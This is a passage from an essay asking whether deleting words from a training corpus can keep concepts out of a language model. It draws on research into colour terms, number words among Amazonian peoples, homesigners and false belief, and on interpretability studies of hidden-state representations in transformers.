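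The same problem affects a test that Baartmans and colleagues devised for paraphrases written by language models. They hid a word *w* in a passage *x*, asked a model to guess it, and measured how much a paraphrase *e* helped:

Δ = log p(w | x, e) − log p(w | x)

A large positive Δ means the paraphrase made the hidden word much easier to guess. But the guessing model has already learned the word from ordinary text, just as Riemer had already learned "H₂O", so the test cannot show that a model trained only on the primes would get the same idea from the same paraphrase.

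Still, the primes can express some ideas that a developer might want to remove. "Very small things can live inside someone's body, and because of this, this someone can die" uses little beyond the primes and conveys a basic idea of infection. It does not distinguish anthrax from smallpox or explain how to grow either, which would take a far longer text. But if Wierzbicka and Goddard are right, such a text is possible, and deleting "virus" and "pathogen" would not prevent it. To prevent it, the developer would have to delete words like "body", "small", "live" and "because".

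### Can a learner gain a concept it could not already express?

Definability concerns what a language can express, and a learner might start with more or fewer concepts than the language has words for. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no one can learn a concept that they could not already express in their internal system of representation.

Fodor's argument starts from the idea that people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis and testing it. A child who learns "grandparent" has to consider the hypothesis that grandparents are parents of parents. To do so, the child must already be able to represent being a parent of a parent, and so learns only that this is what the word means. If a concept cannot be built from others, the hypothesis would have to contain the concept the child is supposed to be learning. He concluded that such concepts must be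 innate, or at least acquired by some process other than learning.

The psychologist Susan Carey rejected this conclusion in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Her main example is counting. Before they can count, children can keep track of three or four separate objects and roughly estimate larger amounts, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. They first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list to recite. Over many months they work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and they apply this to the rest of the list. "Seven", which began as little more than a sound between "six" and "eight", now stands for an exact number. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

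A follower of Fodor can reply that children could not notice the pattern unless they could already represent "one more". In 2006, the psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues raised another problem with an earlier version of Carey's account. They argued that what children know about the first few numbers also fits a system that eventually starts over, as the hours on a clock do. Something besides the list must lead children to the right system, and critics suspect that it is a concept of number the children already have.

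If Fodor is right, restricting a learner's language cannot reduce the range of concepts it can form, because that range was set before it learned anything. For a neural network, the range would depend on what its weights could be adjusted to compute, regardless of the words in its training text. Carey gives language a larger role, because a child who never hears the counting words loses one way of learning exact numbers. But the words help at first only by coming in a fixed order, as other lists do, so deleting them might not prevent a learner from learning exact numbers this way.

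### What definability leaves out

A learner may never find a definition, even one short enough to write down. Beth's theorem does not cover how many examples a learner needs, or whether it will prefer the right definition to another that fits the same examples. Conversely, a learner may use patterns like who takes whom to school to make a good guess about something that its language cannot define, such as who is whose parent.

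A developer who still wanted to make "grandparent" undefinable would need to delete more than "parent". "Mother" and "father" would bring it back, since a parent is a mother or a father. So would "child", or "son" and "daughter". Even "ancestor" would usually be enough, because a parent is an ancestor with no other ancestor in between, except in rare cases like the Greek myth of Antigone, whose mother Jocasta was also her father's mother. The developer would also have to delete "ancestor" and "descendant", then look for less obvious routes like the one through great-grandparents. Most of these words are useful in text that has nothing to do with grandparents, including medical histories, inheritance law and accounts of how children grow up.

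## What people can think without the words for it

Nobody ran the experiment for which Brown designed Loglan, but psychologists have tested linguistic relativity by comparing people whose languages already differ, people who know more or fewer words of the same language, and people who grew up with hardly any language. The tasks usually require no speech, because people can't say a word they don't have. Participants might pick out a matching colour or lay out as many objects as they are shown.

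Much of this work concerns colour and number. People can see the difference between two blues whether or not they have names for them, but nobody can tell at a glance whether there are 19 or 20 spools of thread on a table.

### Two words for blue

Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones, much as English speakers have to choose between "pink" and "red". In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tested whether this makes Russian speakers quicker to tell certain blues apart. Participants saw one blue square above two others and picked the lower square that matched it. Russian speakers answered faster when one of the lower squares was *siniy* and the other *goluboy* than when both were *siniy* or both were *goluboy*. English speakers showed no such advantage.

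The Russian speakers lost their advantage when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits during the task, but kept it when the extra task was spatial. They therefore seem to have been using their words for blue as they compared the squares. If learning Russian had permanently changed how they saw blue, rehearsing digits should not have removed the advantage.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) suspected in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* that the advantage came from the choice of colours. On a light background, people find two dark blues harder to tell apart than two light blues that are equally far apart on a standard colour scale. The Russian speakers in the 2007 experiment were also about 150 milliseconds slower than the English speakers overall, and slow responders tend to show larger differences between easy and hard trials.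 Their slow answers to pairs of dark blues could have made the pairs that crossed the border look fast by comparison. There were only four trials for each pair of colours, so this explanation was hard to check.

Martinovic and colleagues gave 17 Russian speakers and 18 English-speaking controls 40 trials for each pair. Neither group was significantly faster across the border between goluboy and siniy. The experiment differed from the original because their monitor could not show five of the original 20 colours, and nearly all the Russian speakers had also spoken Estonian, Lithuanian or Latvian since early childhood. So they ran another in Moscow, with Russian speakers who knew no other language well or had learned English late. These participants were faster across the border between goluboy and green, but again not across the one between goluboy and siniy.

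More recent work on bilinguals has not settled the question. Italian has *blu* for dark blue and *azzurro* for light blue, while French uses *bleu* for both. In *Lexical color categories in balanced proficient bilinguals*, Simoncelli and Kihlstedt (2025) gave a similar task to 22 Italian speakers, 23 French speakers and 21 people who spoke both languages, and concluded that the bilinguals mostly followed the Italian categories. But their figures are hard to reconcile. They report that the bilinguals were 102 milliseconds slower than the French speakers overall but 206 milliseconds faster on light blues. Since both groups were about 100 milliseconds faster on dark blues than on light ones, the bilinguals should have been much faster than the French speakers on dark blues too, and therefore faster overall.

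All these disputes are about fractions of a second. In the first experiment by Martinovic and colleagues, participants chose the wrong square in only 3 per cent of trials. Simoncelli and Kihlstedt found error rates between 4 and 5.5 per cent in their three groups, which did not differ significantly. French speakers could see which blues matched without a separate word for each. Martinovic and colleagues also asked English speakers to sort the blues into light and dark. The English speakers put the border in almost the same place as the Russian speakers did, although the Russian speakers' border was sharper.

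### Exact numbers among the Pirahã

Like the young children in Carey's account, adults who do not count can only estimate the size of groups of more than three or four objects, and their estimates become less precise as the group grows. They can easily tell 50 objects from 20, but not 50 from 49. If any concept depends on having words for it, the concept of an exact large number is a good candidate.

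The best-known evidence comes from the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, reported that they did very badly on tasks involving more than three objects. They made mistakes even when they only had to lay out one object for each object in a line in front of them. This raised the possibility that they did not understand what it means for two large groups to have exactly the same number of objects.

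In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) first tested three Pirahã words that linguists had translated as "one", "two" and "many". When the experimenters put out one spool of thread and added more, speakers' use of the words fitted those translations. But when the experimenters started with ten spools and removed them one at a time, some speakers used *hói*, the supposed word for "one", for as many as six. It probably means something like "few", in which case the Pirahã have no word even for exactly one.

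Fourteen Pirahã adults then tried to put out as many balloons as there were spools. Nine of them also did the hardest version, in which an experimenter dropped the spools into a cup.

| What the participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| An evenly spaced line of spools alongside their own line of balloons | 54 of 56 |
| A line with the spools in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| A line of spools stretching away from them | 24 of 56 |
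| A line of spools that the experimenter then hid | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped one at a time into a cup they could not see into | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã were almost always right when they could put a balloon next to each spool, so they evidently understood that one balloon too many was a mistake. They had trouble when they had to keep track of a quantity across space or time, and with ten spools they were typically off by one or two. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for keeping track of exact quantities, not the source of the idea. The researchers also suggested that Gordon's participants had made mistakes in the simplest task because the AA batteries he used rolled about on an uneven surface.

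*Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) found that English speakers performed much like the Pirahã when the experimenters kept them from counting. Knowing number words all their lives had apparently not given them another way to remember exactly how many objects they had seen.

The near-perfect result in the simplest task is still disputed. When Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated that task in a study published in 2012, their Pirahã participants could not consistently match more than three objects. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, concludes that language has a fundamental role in recognising larger quantities exactly.

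### How far people can count

The Pirahã differ from Americans in much more than vocabulary. According to *We're only able to mentally represent an exact number* (Young, 2022), some researchers think the Pirahã simply do not care about large exact numbers. A better comparison would be between people who share a culture and a language but know different amounts of the language's counting system.

Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, found such people among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane' language has a full set of number words, but while some adults can count indefinitely, others stop between 6 and 20. The researchers asked 30 adults to count as high as they could, then gave them a matching task. A line of white pebbles stretched away from the participant, who had to lay out the same number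 of glass pebbles from side to side.

According to Young, people who could count above 40 started with 10 pebbles, and the others started with two fewer than their highest count. After a correct answer, the next line had two more pebbles, and after a mistake it had one fewer. Pitt and colleagues used the answers to estimate each person's switch point, where they stopped matching exactly and began to approximate. It averaged 28 pebbles for people who could count above 40 and 7 for the rest, none of whom got beyond 11. Only one person's switch point was higher than their highest count.

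Pitt and colleagues overstate their case when they call this unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact number concepts possible. They did not randomly assign people to learn to count, and people who count further may also have had more schooling or more practice with quantities. But general practice doesn't easily explain why a person's limit falls so consistently at or below their last number word, especially for groups of fewer than ten.

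Knowing the words is not enough either. The high counters all had words for numbers above 40, but they started approximating at an average of 28. In *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) studied 100 Tsimane' children aged 4 to 11 and found that they could usually recite more number words than they could use to count out tokens correctly. Those who had been to school did better. Children need to learn both the words and how to count objects with them.

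The symbols people use for numbers do not have to be words. In Medical Xpress's (2022) account of the Tsimane' study, Gibson says people need some independent way to represent numbers, even ones as small as five or six, but that fingers might work. Patterns of beads on an abacus can represent much larger numbers. Someone who wanted to stop people from thinking about the number 17 would have to take away their number words and also keep them from using other symbols, such as notches in a stick.

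### Children who match without counting

Evidence from Australia seems to point the other way. In *Numerical thought with and without words*, Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues (2008) tested Aboriginal children who spoke only Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages with very few number words, and concluded that the children had the same number concepts as English speakers. The tasks included reproducing a set of counters from memory, adding counters, and matching quantities perceived through different senses. The study tested 20 Warlpiri speakers, 12 Anindilyakwa speakers and 13 English speakers from Melbourne, according to 6abc's *Researchers say numbers aren't needed to count*.

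A companion paper, *Verbal counting and spatial strategies in numerical tasks* (Butterworth and Reeve, 2008), helps explain how they did it. It examined whether children without counting words use space instead, for example by putting each counter where they remember seeing one. A child who remembers seven positions will put out seven counters without needing to represent the number seven. Remembered positions would not help with spools dropped into a cup, so the results of the counter task are compatible with those from the Amazon. It is less clear how a child could use remembered positions to match a series of sounds.

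Other researchers questioned whether the children lacked number words. Gibson told 6abc that the results did not show that understanding exact numbers is independent of language. Meakins pointed out in *Counting on language and cognition* that children between five and seven were probably already hearing people count in English. Anindilyakwa also has number words, including ones for 10, 15 and 20. According to slides by Butterworth, speakers got them from traders from Macassar, in what is now Indonesia, and introduce them to young people only in adolescence.

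### Languages with more numbers than outsiders thought

Outsiders have made bigger mistakes about what a language lacks. Awetý is the language of about 365 people in central Brazil, and the only earlier published description of its number system claimed it was limited to five or ten terms. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included an Awetý linguist, reports that all 12 speakers tested could count to 20 without hesitation. The number expressions describe counting on the body. The one for seven involves a pair of fingers crossing over to the other hand, the one for ten means "our hands are complete", and the one for 20 means "our feet are complete". All the speakers said it was impossible to count past 20 in Awetý.

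The team gave the Awetý speakers 13 tasks, and also gave some of these tasks to 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. When they had to copy a line of blocks that stayed on the table, with the numbers in random order, the Awetý speakers were right 96 per cent of the time and the Portuguese speakers 98 per cent. When they had to put out a block for each knock on a recording, again in random order, the figures were 88 and 93 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that they were equally good. Nobody tested the Awetý speakers on quantities above 20, where a limit set by their number words should appear.

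Researchers in Peru have seen people make up number expressions as they need them. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (Zariquiey, Núñez and colleagues, 2025) covers seven languages that have established words only for "one" and "two", and even these are closer to "single" and "pair". When shown larger groups of pebbles and sticks, 15 speakers described them by combining these words with others such as "hand". In most of the languages five is "hand", but speakers of Marinawa call it "pair and pair and single". For higher numbers, expressions varied between speakers, and the same speaker did not always give the same one twice.

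Zariquiey and colleagues do not regard these expressions as true number words, because the speakers seldom use them and have not agreed on a list. The speakers were also not inventing the idea of exact number, since they knew at least some Spanish number words, which they often borrow in everyday life. Speakers of a related language, Shipibo-Konibo, have a complete decimal system because they borrowed all their words for numbers above two from Quechua, probably in the early eighteenth century.

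### People who grew up without a language

Speakers of Pirahã or Awetý have a complete language, even if it has few or no number words. Deaf people called homesigners have much less. They cannot hear well enough to learn a spoken language and have not had the chance to learn a sign language, so they communicate with their hearing relatives in gestures they have mostly made up.

Homesigners' gestures can have a grammar that nobody taught them. In *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts*, Coppola and Brentari (2014) followed a homesigner in Nicaragua, whom they call Julio, from age 7 to 12. They showed him short scenes in which someone moved an object or the object moved by itself, and recorded his descriptions. In many sign languages, signers shape their hand as if holding the object when a person moves it, and imitate the object's shape when nobody does. Julio used a holding hand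 in 82 per cent of his descriptions of scenes with a person, and imitated the object in 49 per cent of his descriptions of scenes without one. He made the distinction, but less consistently than adult signers do.

Homesigners are much less successful with exact numbers. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) studied adult homesigners in Nicaragua. The people around them count and use money, so studying these homesigners can help separate the effects of language from those of living in a culture without counting. According to *Discover* magazine, the homesigners could match a stack of chips while they could see it, but not after the researchers covered it. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) explain that when homesigners hold up fingers to show how many objects there are, they are exactly right for up to three objects and only approximately right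 for more.

People evidently have to learn how to count on their fingers. Awetý speakers use their fingers and toes in a fixed order that they learned from other people. In Gizmodo's *Without language numbers make no sense*, Spaepen suspects that the homesigners are missing a similar list. Language may matter even for very small numbers. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that deaf children who were exposed to their first language late had difficulty with quantities that people normally recognise without counting.

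#### Understanding that someone else is mistaken

Homesigners spend their lives watching other people, including people who are mistaken, such as a relative who looks for a tool where it used to be. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested whether watching others is enough to learn that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. The study used existing tasks that needed almost no language, and compared four adult homesigners with two other groups in Nicaragua. One group was six deaf people from the first generation to use Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created together at a school starting in the late 1970s. The other was eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

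Each participant chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies. Everyone chose the plate with four, then discovered that those cookies were fake. Later, the experimenter brought in someone who had not seen the plates, and participants could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. The right answer was the plate with four fake cookies, because the newcomer would make the same mistake. In a similar task, participants matched a matchbox with something to light, then found that it contained a key. The correct prediction was that a newcomer would also expect matches.

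None of the four homesigners gave the right answer in either task. Half of each comparison group got the cookie task right, and one of the six signers and three of the eight Spanish speakers got the matchbox task right. The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would act like someone who knew the truth, choosing the plate with two real cookies and matching the box with a lock, so they were not guessing. Yet they could work out what another person saw from the other side of a table and remember what a photograph showed after the scene had changed.

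Four people is a very small sample, especially since many people with a language also failed. Even if homesigners were as good at the cookie task as the comparison groups, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four would fail. The homesigners had also missed far more than words like "think" and "believe", including most conversation and almost all schooling. Gagne and Coppola cite an earlier study as other evidence that such words may matter. In that study, the first generation of Nicaraguan signers used fewer verbs for mental states than the next generation and did worse on false-belief tests.

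### When people need symbols

The strong form of linguistic relativity is wrong about colour. People without a word for a shade can still see it, and it is doubtful whether having the word even makes them faster. Julio's gestures suggest that people can also develop their own ways of expressing differences they notice. People can usually make a distinction that their senses give them, even when they have no word for it.

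Exact large numbers are harder because 17 pebbles don't look different from 18. People can match pebbles one by one while they are in view, but to remember or compare the quantity later, they seem to need a set of symbols and practice using them. Beliefs can't be seen either, and limited evidence from homesigners (deaf people who grew up without access to a conventional language) suggests that watching people is not enough to learn that beliefs can be false. People generally acquire both concepts with help from others. But somebody must have been the first to count to 17, so a lack of number words can make the concept harder to acquire but not impossible.

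### Would a model be more limited or less?

A model trained only on text can't look at two blue squares. If its corpus used the same word for light and dark blue and never otherwise described the difference, the model couldn't learn that they differ. People without number words can still see the pebbles, but a model depends on what people wrote about them. Those people will find it hard to write down how many pebbles they saw, so a corpus in their language would contain few traces of large exact numbers. Removing words from a corpus might therefore also remove much of the evidence a model would need to learn what they describe.

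The homesigners are an even more encouraging example for someone who hopes to limit a model through its language. They lacked words for false beliefs, and although they had watched people act on such beliefs for about thirty years, they did not predict that a newcomer would make a mistake they had just made themselves. If people can miss a concept despite seeing, remembering and living with others, a text-only model might too.

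There are also good reasons to expect a restricted language to limit a model less than it limits a person. The model cannot see, but the people who wrote its training text could. Someone who calls both the midday sky and a police uniform "blue" may also write that the uniform hardly showed in the dark. Unlike a homesigner, a model trained on restricted English also has a complete language apart from the deleted words, with many other symbols to use in their place.

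It also has far more text. Someone who heard or read 20,000 words a day for 80 years would take in about 580 million words. C4, a web corpus of 156 billion tokens, is roughly 200 times as long, assuming an average of three-quarters of a word per token. A regularity too rare for anyone to notice in a lifetime could occur thousands of times in such a corpus.

People can ignore regularities they have no use for, which may be why the Pirahã never developed number words. A model in training cannot ignore exact quantities in the same way, because gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the loss whenever those quantities help predict the next token. Keeping track of quantities may also be easier for a model. The Pirahã made most of their mistakes when they could no longer compare the objects directly, whereas all the text a model is processing stays available to it.

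Comparisons of human languages inside models help little in choosing between these expectations. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) ran words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages through two multilingual models in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*. For each language, they used the models' activations to rank pairs of concepts by similarity, then compared the rankings between languages on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means no relation. The two models averaged 0.91 and 0.93, so they organised the same concepts very differently depending on the language, although the rankings agreed more than chance would predict.

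Some of the difference may come from the method, since the models processed each word without a sentence around it. More importantly, Wang and colleagues chose concepts that the languages have words for. Their results show how a model relates the meanings of words it has seen, but not what happens to a meaning when a developer deletes the word for it from the training data.

False belief would be a good concept to test because stories depend on it so often. A developer could remove "believe", "think", "know" and "mistaken" from a corpus but keep the story of Romeo, who finds Juliet drugged, takes her for dead and drinks poison. A model that predicted characters' actions from the true facts alone would predict that he waits for her to wake up. Its loss would be higher for Romeo and for every other character who acts on a mistake, and training would keep adjusting its weights to reduce that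 loss. A homesigner who wrongly expects a neighbour to act on the truth may never find out why the neighbour did something else, and may have no reason to care.

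## Why training on text produces representations that no word names

Text depends on many things that its writers never mention, including simple ones like the width of the page. Many emails, court rulings and pieces of source code start a new line after a fixed number of characters, so a model trained on them has to predict line breaks as well as words. Writers don't state how wide the lines are or how full the current one is. A person can see when a line is running out, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens, which vary in length.

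Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly. In one passage, the next word was either "tin", which fitted on the line, or "aluminum", which did not, and the model broke the line only before "aluminum".

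A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that carried the count, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. Replacing the activations for the true count with the average activations for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The counts lie in order along a twisting curve in the activations, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in another model.

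### How much a hidden variable is worth

The formula for the loss given earlier, −log p, is known as log loss. Suppose a predictor makes the best possible forecast from some features of the text so far, *F*. Giving it another variable, *Z*, lowers its average loss by

H(X | F) − H(X | F, Z) = I(X; Z | F).

Here *X* is the next token. H(X | F) is the average loss of the best forecast from *F* alone, and H(X | F, Z) is the average loss of the best forecast from both *F* and *Z*. The difference, I(X; Z | F), is the conditional mutual information between *X* and *Z* given *F*. It measures how much, on average, learning *Z* reduces uncertainty about the next token once *F* is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when *Z* does not change the next token's probabilities given *F*.

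*On Experiments* (2025) derives the simpler version without *F* in a few lines. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014), Jiao, Courtade and colleagues required that processing the data never increase the benefit of extra information. They showed that if *X* has at least three possible values, mutual information is the only measure of that benefit that meets this requirement, apart from constant multiples of it.

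*Z* can be anything that affects the text, including something that no token refers to, but a model can use *Z* only by estimating it from the tokens. For example, a source might write only "x" and "y" and always be in one of two hidden states. In state A it writes "x" 90 per cent of the time, and in state B 10 per cent. Before each new token, it switches states with probability 0.1.

A reader who starts with even odds and sees one "x" should now believe that the source is in state A with probability

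0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

The source may switch before it produces the next token, so the probability that it will be in A then is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of another "x" is therefore 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.76. Repeating these steps gives the following figures.

| Text so far | Belief that the source is in A | Forecast that "x" comes next |
|---|---|---|
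| x | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| x x | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| x x y | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| y | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The last two texts both end in "y", but the right forecasts are very different. A predictor that looks only at the last token has to give them the same forecast, and its average loss is 0.556. If it also knew which state the source was in, its loss would fall to 0.471. The difference is I(X; Z | F), where *F* is the last token and *Z* is the state. No model can be certain of the state, but it can get part of this gain by looking further back. Using the last two tokens lowers the loss to 0.537, and using more lowers it a little further. To predict as well as possible, a model has to keep something equivalent to the middle column of the table, although neither "x" nor "y" names A or B.

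### Hidden states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, tracks hidden states in this way. Their main source resembles the one above but has three states and produces the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two. It then produces the letter matching its new state 85 per cent of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5 per cent of the time.

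An ideal reader's belief about this source consists of three probabilities that add up to one, which the researchers plotted as a point in a triangle. The corners of the triangle stand for certainty about one state. Each new letter *x* moves the point according to the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum(ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where η is the row of three current probabilities. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while writing *x*, and dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one. The points for all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern whose parts repeat its overall shape at smaller and smaller scales.

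The researchers trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next letter. They then used linear regression to map the 64 activations in its final layer to the three probabilities. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared. The training data did not label the hidden states or the probabilities an ideal reader would assign to them.

They also checked that the regression had not created the pattern. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which sequences, the regression put all the points at the centre of the triangle.

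A second source repeatedly produces two random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Once a reader knows where each group of three begins, the first digit doesn't help predict the second, but it is essential for predicting the third. The transformer kept such information. Distances between its internal states closely matched those between ideal beliefs (R² of 0.95) and matched those between next-token forecasts much less well (0.31). Information can therefore be worth representing even if it helps predict only a later token and not the next one.

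These sources had at most five hidden states and three tokens, while modern language models have vocabularies of over 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs were present, but not how the model computed them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives an account based on attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found belief patterns in older types of network as well. Some networks needed far fewer dimensions than the number of hidden states in the source would suggest, so a model may track what matters for prediction without using the same categories as the person who designed the source.

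### From poker to ordinary prose

Poker players must also form beliefs about things they cannot see. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with shared ones. The simulated players differed in how often they raised and bluffed. The notation recorded the cards and bets but had no term for a pair or a player's chance of winning.

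A linear probe identified the type of hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 80 per cent of the time, and a two-layer probe about 98 per cent. There were too few straights and flushes to test. The researchers then hid everyone's private cards except the first player's and trained a two-layer probe to estimate that player's chance of winning. The correlation between its estimates and the simulated chances was 0.59, so the estimates accounted for only about a third of the variation in those chances.

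The result for the chance of winning is weak for another reason. A two-layer probe can do some computation itself, so it may have calculated the odds from the model's representation of the cards. Kamel and colleagues themselves argue that a linear probe should be able to recover a model's beliefs.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in text much closer to ordinary prose. While Google's model Gemma 2 was writing, Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, chosen so that readers would find their effects hard to spot. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before Jerpelea switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text.

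A linear probe on the new model identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing and 76 per cent for an ideal reader who knew exactly how Gemma had produced the text. The probe recovered the ideal reader's full set of probabilities less well, with an R² of 0.49. Jerpelea also trained a second model on text that Gemma had written without being pushed. That model did not track the ideal reader's beliefs, although the probe still identified the direction more often than chance, probably because all eight directions correspond to features of ordinary language. Gemma wrote both corpora, and neither named the hidden variable. They differed mainly in that only the first contained evidence of it.

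It is less certain that models form beliefs of this kind about natural text, where nobody knows the hidden variables in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched a larger version of Gemma 2 and found 13 groups of features that looked like beliefs about three or more alternatives. In five of the groups, the combination of features predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. One of the five seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. But when Levinson tried to steer the model's writing by changing these features, the random groups worked about as well as most of the real ones. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

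### What happens to the gain when words disappear

Suppose a developer wants to keep *Z* out of a model. Deleting the words for *Z* leaves the gain I(X; Z | F) above zero if some of the remaining text still depends on *Z* in a way that *F* does not capture. Deleting all the text that depends on *Z* reduces the gain to zero. For example, a model trained on a corpus without the words "line", "width" and "character" would still have to predict line breaks. If the developer instead removed the line breaks and kept the words, the model could learn to talk about line widths but would have no use for a running count of characters.

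Deleting the words usually reduces the gain, because they were among the tokens that *Z* helped to predict. For example, knowing that a story involves money helps a model predict the word "money". Deleting the words can also make *Z* harder to estimate, since no passage will mention it outright.

A gain of zero does not prove success, because *Z* also adds nothing if *F* already contains the same information. For example, a model that represents who is a parent of whom may gain nothing from a separate representation of grandparents, since "parent" is enough to define "grandparent". The developer would need to know how much *Z* adds to a model that has no other source of the same information. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a concept like money, because that requires the true probabilities of English text.

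### Why a gain is not enough

Training does not reward a model for representing *Z* if *Z* would not help predict any token, although a representation might still arise as a by-product. A model may also fail to represent a variable that would help. The loss is an average over the whole corpus, so a variable that matters in one document in a million has little effect on it. A small model may use its capacity for more common patterns, and any model needs enough examples to distinguish a real pattern from a coincidence.

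The pattern may also be too hard to compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. In principle the messages reveal the opponent's plans, but someone who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a limited family of predictors, *V*. If *T* is the text so far and *X* is the next token, the usable information is

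I_V(T → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | T),

where each H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve. If the family includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a network of limited size, it can be close to zero even when the ordinary mutual information is large.

Limited computing power can also lead a model to learn concepts that played no part in producing its data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether each cell on a grid is on or off. A model with unlimited computing power could apply the rules to every cell, but a limited one does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as the small "gliders" that travel across the grid, even though they appear nowhere in the rules. A developer who listed everything that went into producing a corpus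 could still miss concepts like these.

### Shortcuts

A model may also find a simpler feature that predicts the text nearly as well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens describing the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. If it had already learned Newton's law of gravity, it should have needed few examples to predict the other forces.

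The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravitation. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities did recover the law.

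Vafa and colleagues also trained models on the steps of a walker on a row of five squares. The walker can go left, go right or stay put, but can't step off either end. The models' top predictions were always legal steps. When the researchers fine-tuned them on new tasks, though, the models tended to treat different squares as the same if the same steps were legal there. They had apparently learned more about which steps were possible than about where the walker was.

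Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and giving each interval its own token. The model had to learn which tokens stood for nearby places, and it did so only roughly. In experiments with a simpler curve, Liu and colleagues found that using fewer tokens gave a much better map, because the model saw each one more often. A smaller vocabulary can therefore make hidden structure easier to find, which is the opposite of what a restricted language is supposed to do. However, merging neighbouring numbers differs from deleting the words for a subject.

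Liu and colleagues then gave their models exact coordinates instead of tokens and varied how many past positions the models could see. With 100 positions, a model represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The formula for the gain helps explain this, because once a model knows the ellipse and where the planet is on it, the force adds almost nothing to the forecast.

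Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for discovering the mechanism behind the data. This is only mildly reassuring for someone who wants to control a model's capabilities, because predicting where a planet will be next year does not require the law of gravity. The models that relied on ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions than those that relied on forces.

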